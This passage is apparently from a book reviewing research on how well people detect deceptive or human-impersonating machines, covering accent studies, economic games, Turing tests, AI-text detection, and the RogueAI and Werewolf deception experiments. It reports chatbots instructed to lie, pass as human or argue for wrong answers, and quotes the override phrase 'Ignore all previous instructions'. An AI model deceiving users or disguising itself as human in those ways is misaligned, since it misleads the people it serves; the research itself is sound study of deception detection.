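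Akehurst and colleagues also mention a 2000 study by Bond and Atoum, in which judges leaned toward believing foreigners who were speaking their native language. Perhaps the visible strain of getting by in a second language makes people more suspicious than foreignness does. A chatbot is more foreign than any traveler but shows no such strain, so it might never arouse this kind of suspicion.

### Accents and belief

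In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) argued that accents make people less believable even when the listener has no prejudice. Accented speech takes more effort to understand, and listeners might mistake that effort for a sign that the statement is false, which would be an everyday example of processing fluency affecting belief.

One experiment tested whether an accent makes a statement seem less true. Native and non-native speakers recorded trivia such as "Ants don't sleep". Thirty Americans first recorded a few statements themselves, supposedly for later participants, so they knew that speakers only read out what the experimenter gave them. This was meant to remove any reason to distrust the speakers themselves. The participants then listened to the recordings and marked each statement on a 14-centimeter line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".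 The marks averaged 7.59 centimeters for native speakers, 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for those with a heavy one. An accent therefore lowered the mark by about 5% of the line.

In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 participants beforehand that they were studying whether speech that is hard to understand seems less believable. A mild accent then no longer made speech less believable to participants, but a heavy accent still did.

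Psychologists have cited this result widely, but it has not held up well. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to extend it but could not reproduce it. They played trivia statements to 65 students in native, Korean and Brazilian accents, and the accent did not affect how much the students believed them. They then asked 60 other students to estimate the prices of products after hearing spoken reviews. The accented reviews were clearly harder to understand, but the accent had no effect on the estimates. The students were paying attention, since they gave much higher prices after positive reviews than after negative ones. Background noise also made statements harder to follow without making them less believable, though those groups were small.

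Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, tested whether repetition increases belief in a statement less when people first hear it in a foreign accent, as it should if accented speech is harder to process. The accent did not weaken the effect of repetition or make the statements seem less true, even though a separate group of listeners rated the foreign speakers' voices less favorably on social traits. People can evidently hold a low opinion of a type of speaker and still believe what such speakers say. If the same is true of machines, surveys showing that people distrust AI will be a poor guide to whether they believe a particular answer.

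Processing fluency can still affect belief, since repeated statements did seem truer in this experiment too. But it is now doubtful that a foreign accent affects belief much by making speech harder to process. Even if Lev-Ari and Keysar were entirely right, their finding would show only that speech loses a little credibility when it is harder than usual to understand, not that text gains credibility when it is easier than usual to read. They also didn't test whether listeners could tell the true trivia from the false. The accent research therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that fluent machines get past people's defenses.

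### Games with a machine partner

Accents are at best an indirect guide to how people treat machines. Economists have studied this more directly by having people play for money against partners they know to be machines. These studies often find that people cooperate less with machines than with humans, which researchers call the machine penalty. Whether this penalty reflects the wariness that the theory of protective suspicion predicts depends on what the player stands to lose.

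In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Letting the second player decide makes sense only if the first player trusts them not to take everything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player may therefore defect out of greed or out of fear that the other will defect.

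*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 604 players in the United States with 600 in Japan. Each played one game, once, with either a human or an AI agent, and knew which. The researchers told players that the AI was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as humans are. In fact, it cooperated with the same probability as human players had in the same role, so players had as much reason to trust it as to trust a human.

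| Share of players who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The first player in the Trust game needs to be wary, because the second player can leave them with nothing. Americans in this role were about as willing to rely on an AI as on a human. The large difference was in the second player's choice, where wariness has no purpose because the first player has already cooperated and can do nothing more. Three quarters of Americans shared the points with a human who had trusted them, but only a third did so with an AI.

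Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, which means taking advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative human. They found it in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. American players expected an AI to cooperate nearly as often as a human (51% against 59%, a difference that could easily be chance). Yet among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and only 54% with an AI.

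Japanese players treated human and AI partners much more alike than American players did. Karpus and colleagues describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, which slightly overstates their results. When they combined second players in the Trust game with players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected cooperation, 69% of the Japanese cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is better evidence that Japanese players exploited AI less than Americans did, though it comes mainly from the Trust game. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, and the American data are older, so players in either country might behave differently now.

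### What people expect of a machine

The American and Japanese players generally did not expect machines to take advantage of them, which suggests they were not wary of machines. A study with actual language models also suggests this.

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a game called the beauty contest. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, their average will be around 50, so a number near 33 is a sensible guess. But if they work this out too, a lower number is better, and the same reasoning then leads to still lower numbers. Game theory predicts that perfectly rational players will all pick zero, because then nobody can gain by changing. People usually choose much higher numbers.

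The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against other students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by picking the same number so that everyone could share the prize. The students played each other first, so practice may explain part of the change. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session most open to this problem, the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant.

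Both models chose 50, so the students' expectations about them were wrong, though these were early versions and current ones would probably play differently. The students had little reason to discover their mistake. With two opponents at 50, any number from 0 to 49 wins, so a student who chose zero because they wrongly believed the models were brilliant or kind would still win. The students also learned the results only at the end.

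Expecting cooperation is the opposite of being vigilant, and it could be harmful where interests conflict. However, the sample was only four students, and what they said about sharing a prize may not apply to how they would interpret a sales recommendation.

### Wariness or a clear conscience

Americans did not expect machines to cheat them, but their guilt ratings suggest they cheated the machines because doing so did not bother them much. Karpus and colleagues asked players afterward how they felt. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, and those who had exploited an AI averaged 0.7. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 and felt about the same after exploiting a human. But the players answered after seeing the result, so the ratings can't show that a lack of guilt caused the choice.

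The AI's points in that experiment were also worth nothing to anyone. Exploiting it only lowered a computer's score, and it isn't obvious that a person should feel guilty about that. This problem is common across the field. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 never told participants what happened to the money a machine earned, and that only nine passed it on to a human.

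The researchers then ran their own experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. Some participants divided money between themselves and a passive partner, while others did so after the partner had made a first move. The partner could not act after the division in either case, so choosing selfishly could not protect participants from the partner. Participants chose the less selfish division about 30% of the time with a human partner and about 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person, either its programmer or another participant. This fell to 13% if the machine kept its earnings and to 9% if nobody received them.

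People were therefore less generous mainly because nobody could benefit, and only slightly because a machine was in between. That is much better explained by a lack of concern for machines than by suspicion of them. A real conflict of interest exists only when somebody stands to gain from what the machine does, and people treated the machine most generously in those cases.

Another group, which received no information about the machine's earnings, shared 14% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as when the machine kept the money. Von Schenk and colleagues compared what people said about the earnings with answers from a follow-up study. They conclude that people believe whatever is convenient, because believing that nobody is behind the machine lets them take the money in good conscience. Outside the laboratory that belief is usually wrong, because commercial assistants such as the bookseller's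 have owners who profit.

Decision times are also relevant, since checking an opponent for bad intentions should take time. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo played all three. Compared with their decisions against the supposed human, participants spent about 12% less time when they thought they were facing a language model and about 18% less when they thought they were facing a rule-based program. One would expect people on their guard to take longer, though quick decisions don't prove inattention, because a player who has settled on defecting has little to think about.

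Wariness may still play a role in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fear of betrayal is a good reason to defect, and some players may have feared it more from a machine. But in experiments that can separate fear from indifference, indifference explains more of the machine penalty. The penalty is therefore poor evidence that people have defenses against manipulative machines.

### Promises, and learning from experience

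In most of these games the machine could not say anything, so it had no chance to mislead. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let it talk in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. In their study, 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, partners exchanged messages and often agreed to cooperate, but these agreements were not binding.

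Some students played with other humans and some with GPT-4 agents. The researchers had instructed all the agents to write persuasive messages to influence their partner's choice, so the agents' behavior was strategic whatever their goals. They gave each agent one of three personalities. Selfish agents played only for their own score, cooperative agents played for the best joint result, and fair agents played for a balance of the two that slightly favored themselves.

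Students who knew that their partners were machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other students did with humans, but they cooperated less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and students took advantage of them despite rating them more trustworthy than other students rated human partners. Researchers therefore cannot use trust in a machine to measure cooperation with it, or cooperation to measure trust.

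Students rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, more likable and fairer than human partners. These agents broke promises only occasionally, while the humans in the experiment often did, so the rating may have been deserved and is not proof that a smooth-talking machine can fool people. Wang and colleagues also found that students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises and less with agents that broke none or many. This is only a correlation, and the agents differed in other ways too, so it does not show that breaking a promise now and then earns respect.

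The results for the selfish agents are the most informative about self-protection. These agents frequently promised to cooperate and then defected. Students cooperated with them least of all and generally expected other students in their position to defect too. Students had a new partner every round, so they could not have been punishing a particular agent for what it had done. Unlike the bookseller's customer, they saw both players' choices after each round, which gave them clear feedback on how machines in this experiment behaved.

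But the students reached agreements with selfish agents about as often as with humans, and then broke those agreements more often than with any other partner. They appear to have protected themselves by ignoring promises rather than working out which ones were sincere. The experiment could not have shown whether they could tell sincere promises from insincere ones, because each student met only one type of agent. To measure that ability, researchers would have to mix selfish and fair agents and ask students to predict, after reading the messages but before seeing the result, which agents would keep their word.

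Experience does not necessarily remove people's prejudices about machines. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48% with each of the supposed machines. They were also less willing to resume cooperation after conciliatory moves by the opponent they knew to be a language model. The same model played every opponent, so these differences began with the label, although the model also reacted to how people treated it. These figures are averages over 50 rounds, which can hide a gap that narrowed as people learned.

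The labels affected men and women differently. Men cooperated most with the supposed human and least with the supposed rule-based program, while women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the supposed language model. With only 15 men and 15 women, this result may not hold up in a larger study, but it suggests that people distinguish between kinds of machines.

### Machines on one's own side

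The idea that people treat machines as outsiders also assumes that machines stay outsiders. Sun, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, tested this by presenting AI agents as members of the participant's own group or of another group. They also varied whether the agents seemed humanlike. Participants played a trust game, 160 of them in a laboratory in China and another 160 online in the United States. In both studies, they trusted agents from their own group more, and they also trusted humanlike agents more. In the American study, a feeling of emotional connection explained part of the difference.

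So people do apply group loyalties to machines, but they don't necessarily treat all machines as outsiders. The experiment did not vary whether an agent deserved trust, so it shows a change in how readily people trust in general, not in how accurately they judge. A more serious problem with relying on suspicion of outsiders to protect the public is that the designer decides which group a machine appears to belong to. A bookseller could introduce its assistant as a fellow member of the customer's reading club, with a human name and a favorite author, without changing its instructions about the sponsored novel.

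## Telling machines from people

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which witness is human.

Turing proposed his test as a way to judge machine intelligence, but it also measures how well people recognize a machine that is pretending to be human. Recent results range from an experiment in which nearly everyone identified the machine to one in which interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time.

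### Five minutes with two strangers

The 73% comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. The machine was usually a language model, but in some games it was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If interrogators had failed to spot ELIZA, it would have shown that the test was too easy to pass.

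Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats.

| Machine | Persona | Time limit | Interrogators who picked the real human |
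|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 79% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 64% |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 27% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 83% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 41% |

Interrogators had a d-prime of −0.87 against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so they noticed a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that people compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and a real person may not fit that idea well. The human witnesses weren't told to play a slangy 19-year-old, as the model was, and might have done as well as the model if they had been.

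Interrogators judged even ELIZA to be human in 23% of its five-minute games. Some did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

### Why the tests disagree

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) attributes many of the machines' successes to lax testing. It contrasts Jones and Bergen's work with an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, in which participants chatted for as long as they liked with a human and GPT-4 Turbo. All but one participant (97%) identified the machine.

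More time is probably not the main explanation. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, people exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues also mention a small WhatsApp test in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in about seven minutes in nine out of ten sessions.

The choice of model and its instructions seem to matter more. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators had little trouble identifying GPT-4o, another older model, in five minutes when it had no persona. Giving GPT-4.5 the persona cut their accuracy from 64% to 27%. In an earlier test with one witness at a time, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

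To measure how the test's setup affects accuracy, Rahimov and colleagues used the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the test. In the simple version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the stricter version, they chatted with a human and the AI side by side for five minutes, after a quiz that screened out inattentive participants. The interrogator and the human witness both earned a bonus if the interrogator got it right. Accuracy rose from 68% in the simple version to 93% in the stricter one when the model had no special instructions, and from 44% to 71% when it was told to act human.

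These percentages are hard to compare. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so its accuracy figure measures only how often people recognized machines. Rahimov and colleagues also changed several things at once, with only 29 to 41 people in each condition. Still, the bonus is a plausible reason for the better results, because it gave the human witness a reason to help the interrogator. Nobody in Jones and Bergen's test earned more for a correct answer. Even a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B, with humanlike instructions, fooled 29% of interrogators under the stricter rules.

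The size and makeup of the samples also matter. Temtsin and colleagues had only about 30 to 40 participants, if one mistake lowered accuracy to 97%, while Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 five-minute games. Jones and Bergen's students did somewhat better than their online participants, perhaps because students could ask about campus life. Even so, the students judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human 69% of the time.

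### A harder test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted before collecting data that judges in Finland would identify a language model more often than chance, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They also drew on earlier research without machines, in which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

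In 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, judges were right about as often as they were wrong, with 17 correct final judgments, 16 incorrect and three undecided. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, which is further evidence that time alone does not expose a machine. But judges asked only about five questions each and were also answering other people's questions. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which removed a possible clue. With so few games, judges' true accuracy could still be as high as about two thirds.

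Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it for suitable instructions, and had it follow the ones it proposed. These told it to play a young adult who types quickly on a phone, leaves sentences incomplete, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, had thought models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently do both, at least when asked.

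### What to ask

Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games relied on small talk, and half asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about the weather or being human were among the least useful. Models learn from many written descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind, which they can imitate.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to override a model's instructions (e.g. "Ignore all previous instructions"). Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

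Many interrogators said they chose a witness because of a typo or a turn of phrase, and some cited only a gut feeling. They were right more often when they pointed to how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or to something the witness did not know. Not knowing something now suggests that a witness is human, because a model has to fake ignorance.

In Finland, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The model, in relaxed, spoken Finnish, advised worrying less about what others think. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the model for the human because it had left out a comma and used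 slang.

Judges did slightly better when they considered the memories, tastes or habits a respondent revealed. They seemed to do better still when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, but that result comes from only 24 rounds and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The benefit of personal details seems to contradict Jones and Bergen, who found questions about human experience unhelpful. However, Segersven and Henttonen classified each round by the judge's reasoning, not the question, so the Bitcoin round counts as a judgment of language. Personal questions may help only if the judge pays attention to the content of the answer. Judges who had used personal details at least once also ended up less confident, so people may not realize which of their methods work.

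The subject of the conversation may also matter. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model mastered climbing slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Online crowds

People reading an online discussion usually cannot question everyone in it. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had language models write artificial discussions on the same topics as real ones from the forum site Reddit. They then showed 203 people a real discussion and an artificial one side by side and asked which was human.

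Participants were right 61% of the time, a d-prime of about 0.4. That is better than people usually do at detecting human lies, but still weak. They recognized GPT-4o's discussions more often than Llama 3 70B's (66% against 56%), possibly because Llama's training included more informal conversation. Accuracy peaked for discussions of eight comments and fell to nearly chance at 16, perhaps because people got tired.

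The most successful readers usually cited tone, saying the artificial discussions lacked sarcasm and humor or seemed too formal and polite. The researchers had told the models to behave like Reddit users but had not given them personas, so more careful instructions could probably remove some of these clues.

Social media users do not normally see a genuine discussion beside the artificial one. Someone judging a single account has to decide how suspicious to be, and might be more suspicious of accounts whose politics they dislike. That would change their response bias without improving their sensitivity.

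### Machines in group games

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest, the villagers, try to identify them and vote them out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, had 14 people, each with over 1,000 games of experience, play with and against language models. The humans then had to say whether each of the other players was a person or an AI.

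Players correctly identified GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time, but Ye and colleagues' model only 48.9% of the time. That model was trained on games by 17 experienced players, including notes on their reasoning, and then improved through games with other models. A version without this second stage was identified 53.0% of the time, so imitating experts seems to have contributed most to the model's ability to pass as human. Because the 48.9% is only a hit rate, it may just reflect players' reluctance to call anyone an AI, although Ye and colleagues treat it as worse than chance.

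Middle-school students did much better in a different game. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), they sat in the same room and chatted anonymously with one another and with an equal number of AI doubles. Each double used GPT-4o mini, a small model, to imitate one student's interests and writing style. After 100 seconds, everyone voted on whom to eliminate.

On the first day at a summer camp, 79.3% of the students' votes correctly identified AI doubles. This rose to 86.7% on the second day, even though the doubles had more personal information by then and wrote more like the students. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance, but a separate analysis of 215 votes also found that students did better on the second day.

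Random voting would also have been fairly accurate. With three students and three doubles in a game, a student choosing at random among the other five players would pick a double 60% of the time. Students could easily recognize their own double, too, since it was claiming to be them.

The students' methods changed more clearly than their scores. The share of messages that exploited a weakness of the doubles, such as something they could not know, rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One student asked what color the wall was. Another found that a double would say there were six people in the chat, although only three of the six players were human. Students also spent more of their messages coordinating votes. Their success depended partly on being in the same room, which strangers on the internet rarely are.

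### Recognizing AI writing

People reading a text usually cannot question its writer, so they have to judge from the words alone, and most do badly. In six experiments published by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in 2023, 4,600 people judged whether a human or an AI had written short self-descriptions. The participants were right 50–52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The same paper reports that training people to recognize text by GPT-3, an early language model, raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

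Later work on news articles found much the same result. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) rated articles by six language models as no more machine-like than human ones. Even small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o. Readers differed in response bias, with some distrusting nearly every article and others trusting nearly every article, whoever had written it. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 articles, so readers may have been learning.

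People can also fail to recognize human writing. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* compared Japanese texts by people and by seven language models. Readers identified Claude 3.5's texts as AI-written 56.8% of the time, their best result for any model, but identified human texts as human only 31.5% of the time. Readers could also answer that they were unsure, so these figures are not directly comparable with results from tests that allow only two answers.

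Professional knowledge does little to help people recognize AI text. In a study summarized by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d-prime of about 0.5. In another, psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from answers by experts. Even applied linguists failed to identify AI-written research abstracts in an experiment described in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025).

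### Readers who can tell

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words, half by professional writers and half by a language model given the same headlines. Four of the readers did not use language models for writing. They correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but mistook 52.5% of the human ones for AI. Their d-prime was about 0.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

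Five other readers often used language models for writing or editing. They identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled only 3.3% of the human ones as AI, which gives a d-prime of about 3.3. They had no special training, and nobody told them which answers were right. Their majority vote misclassified one of 300 articles across five experiments.

Both groups looked at vocabulary, grammar and tone, but the inexperienced readers misinterpreted them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, although professional writers use fancy words too. They expected humans to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook the work of many human journalists for machine writing.

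The experienced readers knew the models' habits, such as frequent use of words like "testament" and "crucial", examples that always came in threes, and vaguely optimistic endings. They were suspicious when everyone quoted in an article spoke in the same polished way. Human journalists kept writing "says", while the models used alternatives such as "notes" and "explains". One reader noticed recurring names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Each reader relied on different clues, which helps explain why the group did so well.

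Russell and colleagues then tried to fool these readers. They switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had GPT-4o paraphrase its articles, and used o1-Pro, a model the readers had not seen before. Finally, they asked the readers to list the clues they used and told o1-Pro to avoid those clues. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in this last experiment.

Some individuals did much worse. One of the five had caught every Claude article but only 17% of the o1-Pro articles, and none of those written to avoid the readers' clues. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, the same mistake the judges in Finland made. Another reader, who relied heavily on typical AI words and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but mistook 30% of the human ones for AI.

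Expertise of this kind could therefore become outdated as models change their habits. Readers who keep using new models may keep up, but a test of five people on articles by 2024 models cannot show that they will. After one reader did exceptionally well in a first trial, Russell and colleagues recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds. The result shows that people can acquire this skill, but it is a poor guide to how many have it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open whether Amazon reviewers who complain about AI-written books have identified them correctly.

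Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them in the Turing test. Chatbot use is probably too broad a measure, since someone can ask for recipes every day without studying the prose. Readers of an article also see hundreds of words in something close to a model's usual style, while witnesses in the Turing test sent messages of at most 300 characters. The most successful models there also had instructions to write like a teenager.

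### Knowing it is a machine

Participants in the chat tests and the school game had to find the machine, but they already knew that one was present and that its aim was to pass for human. A reader as skilled as Russell and colleagues' experts could tell that a language model had written the bookseller's warm description of the promoted novel and still not know that a publisher had paid for it.

In ten of the Werewolf games, Ye and colleagues' model played all the werewolves against human villagers, and it won seven. Villagers who knew how the researchers had divided the teams could have found their enemies just by finding the machines. The bookseller's customers can't do this, because an honest assistant and a sponsored one are both machines, and may be the same model with different instructions. Testing whether people can tell those two apart requires an experiment in which they question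 two speakers they already know are machines.

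## Telling a deceptive AI from an honest one

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbots were suspects in a fictional crime, such as sending an insulting email from the festival's account. The innocent chatbot had instructions to always tell the truth, and the guilty one was allowed to lie but did not have to. Each tried to persuade the player to shut off the other. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot saw the other's answers.

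Players shut off the guilty chatbot in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. Random guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time, so the players had some ability to tell the deceptive chatbot from the honest one. Their d-prime was 0.24, almost the same as for human lies. The result therefore doesn't suggest that lying machines are easier or harder to catch than lying people, although the players had the advantage of asking their own questions.

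Players also knew that one of the chatbots was guilty, so the game could not test Maynard's idea that fluent machines keep people from becoming suspicious.

### What the players tried

In about two thirds of the games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions. Players who did this more were not significantly more accurate. Asking about details of the case, such as timestamps and access logs, did not help either. Players who did so were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest. Both chatbots knew the basic facts of the case, and players had nothing to check the answers against because the crime was invented. This would have made it hard to follow Levine's advice to compare what a speaker says with known facts.

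Asking more questions made little difference either. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In 28 games, players asked one chatbot what the other would say, as in the riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. This trick works only if the liar has to lie every time, and these players did no better than the others.

In 37.1% of games, the player accused a chatbot. These players reached the right verdict only 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who made no accusation. A gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if accusations made no difference, so it may not be real. If it is real, one explanation, suggested by Candussio and colleagues, is that accusers had already made up their minds and gave the guilty chatbot a chance to deny the crime convincingly. An innocent chatbot would deny it too,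 so the player learns little and has used up a question. But players may also have accused a chatbot because they were already stuck, in which case the accusation did not cause the wrong verdict.

### The clues they missed

The guilty chatbot answered slightly differently from the innocent one. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the innocent one, and it asked the player questions three times as often. Its answers averaged 71 words, compared with 75. A simple statistical model that combined these clues with the use of ellipses picked the guilty chatbot 75.6% of the time, which is a d-prime of 0.98, about four times the players' figure.

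Candussio and colleagues conclude that the guilty chatbot's way of speaking reliably gave it away, and that players seem to have ignored this. Players did miss useful information, but comparing them with the model is somewhat unfair. The researchers trained the model on about 330 games at a time, with the guilty chatbot labeled, and tested it on the rest, while a player found out who was guilty only after choosing. The researchers also examined the clues across all the games before building the model, which may have made it look better than it would on new games.

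The clues are much harder to see in a single game. At the average rates, the guilty chatbot would ask the player roughly one question per game, and the innocent one would ask one every three games. A player without the researchers' data would have little reason to think that this difference mattered.

A cruder rule, which always picks the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time, a d-prime of 0.39. With 415 games, the players' true accuracy was plausibly between 52% and 61%, so they may have been nearly as good as this rule. But length was the weakest clue in the statistical model, so someone who watched for questions instead might have beaten both the players and the word-count rule.

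These clues may not carry over to other AI systems. The researchers had instructed the guilty chatbot to deflect certain questions, such as how it had sent the email, so some of its evasiveness came from those instructions. All the answers also came from one model and were mostly or entirely in Italian. A model instructed to answer plainly might not show the same clues.

Language models seem able to disguise false statements. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a model was better than people at rewriting deceptive statements to seem truthful, though it had to fool a computer program, not a person. People were better at making true statements seem deceptive, and they added the signs of lying that theories of deception predict, so they evidently know something about how liars talk, even if they make little use of it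 when judging others.

Computer programs are sometimes better than people at detecting human lies too, according to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), so the gap in the festival game may not be specific to AI. Giving people a better method may not fully close it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an automated lie detector that scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who saw its verdicts before making their own scored 0.76, lower than if they had simply copied it.

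### Hidden-role games

The festival game was short, and a liar who has to keep up a story for longer may be easier to catch. Werewolf lasts for several rounds of discussion and voting. Ye and colleagues' model won seven of ten games as the werewolves against human villagers, while human werewolves won five of ten against villagers played by the model. A difference of two games is far too small to show that the model deceived better than the humans did.

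Winning is also an imperfect measure of detection, because a villager may correctly suspect a werewolf but fail to persuade the others, or may vote one out by luck. To measure detection, researchers would have to ask each villager privately whom they suspected before every vote, and compare the results for human and machine werewolves.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared human and machine liars more directly, but without human judges. They had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, another name for Werewolf, and name the two players it thought were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of transcripts from games among language models and 58.6% of those from games among people. The researchers conclude that the models deceive more effectively. But the models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, so GPT-4 Turbo had very different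 evidence to judge in the two sets of games. Transcripts that confuse GPT-4 Turbo also may not confuse a person.

### Advice that is sometimes false

Outside games, people can usually compare what a machine tells them with some knowledge of their own. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it while chatting with a human persuader and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random selection of questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

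| Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| When it was correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

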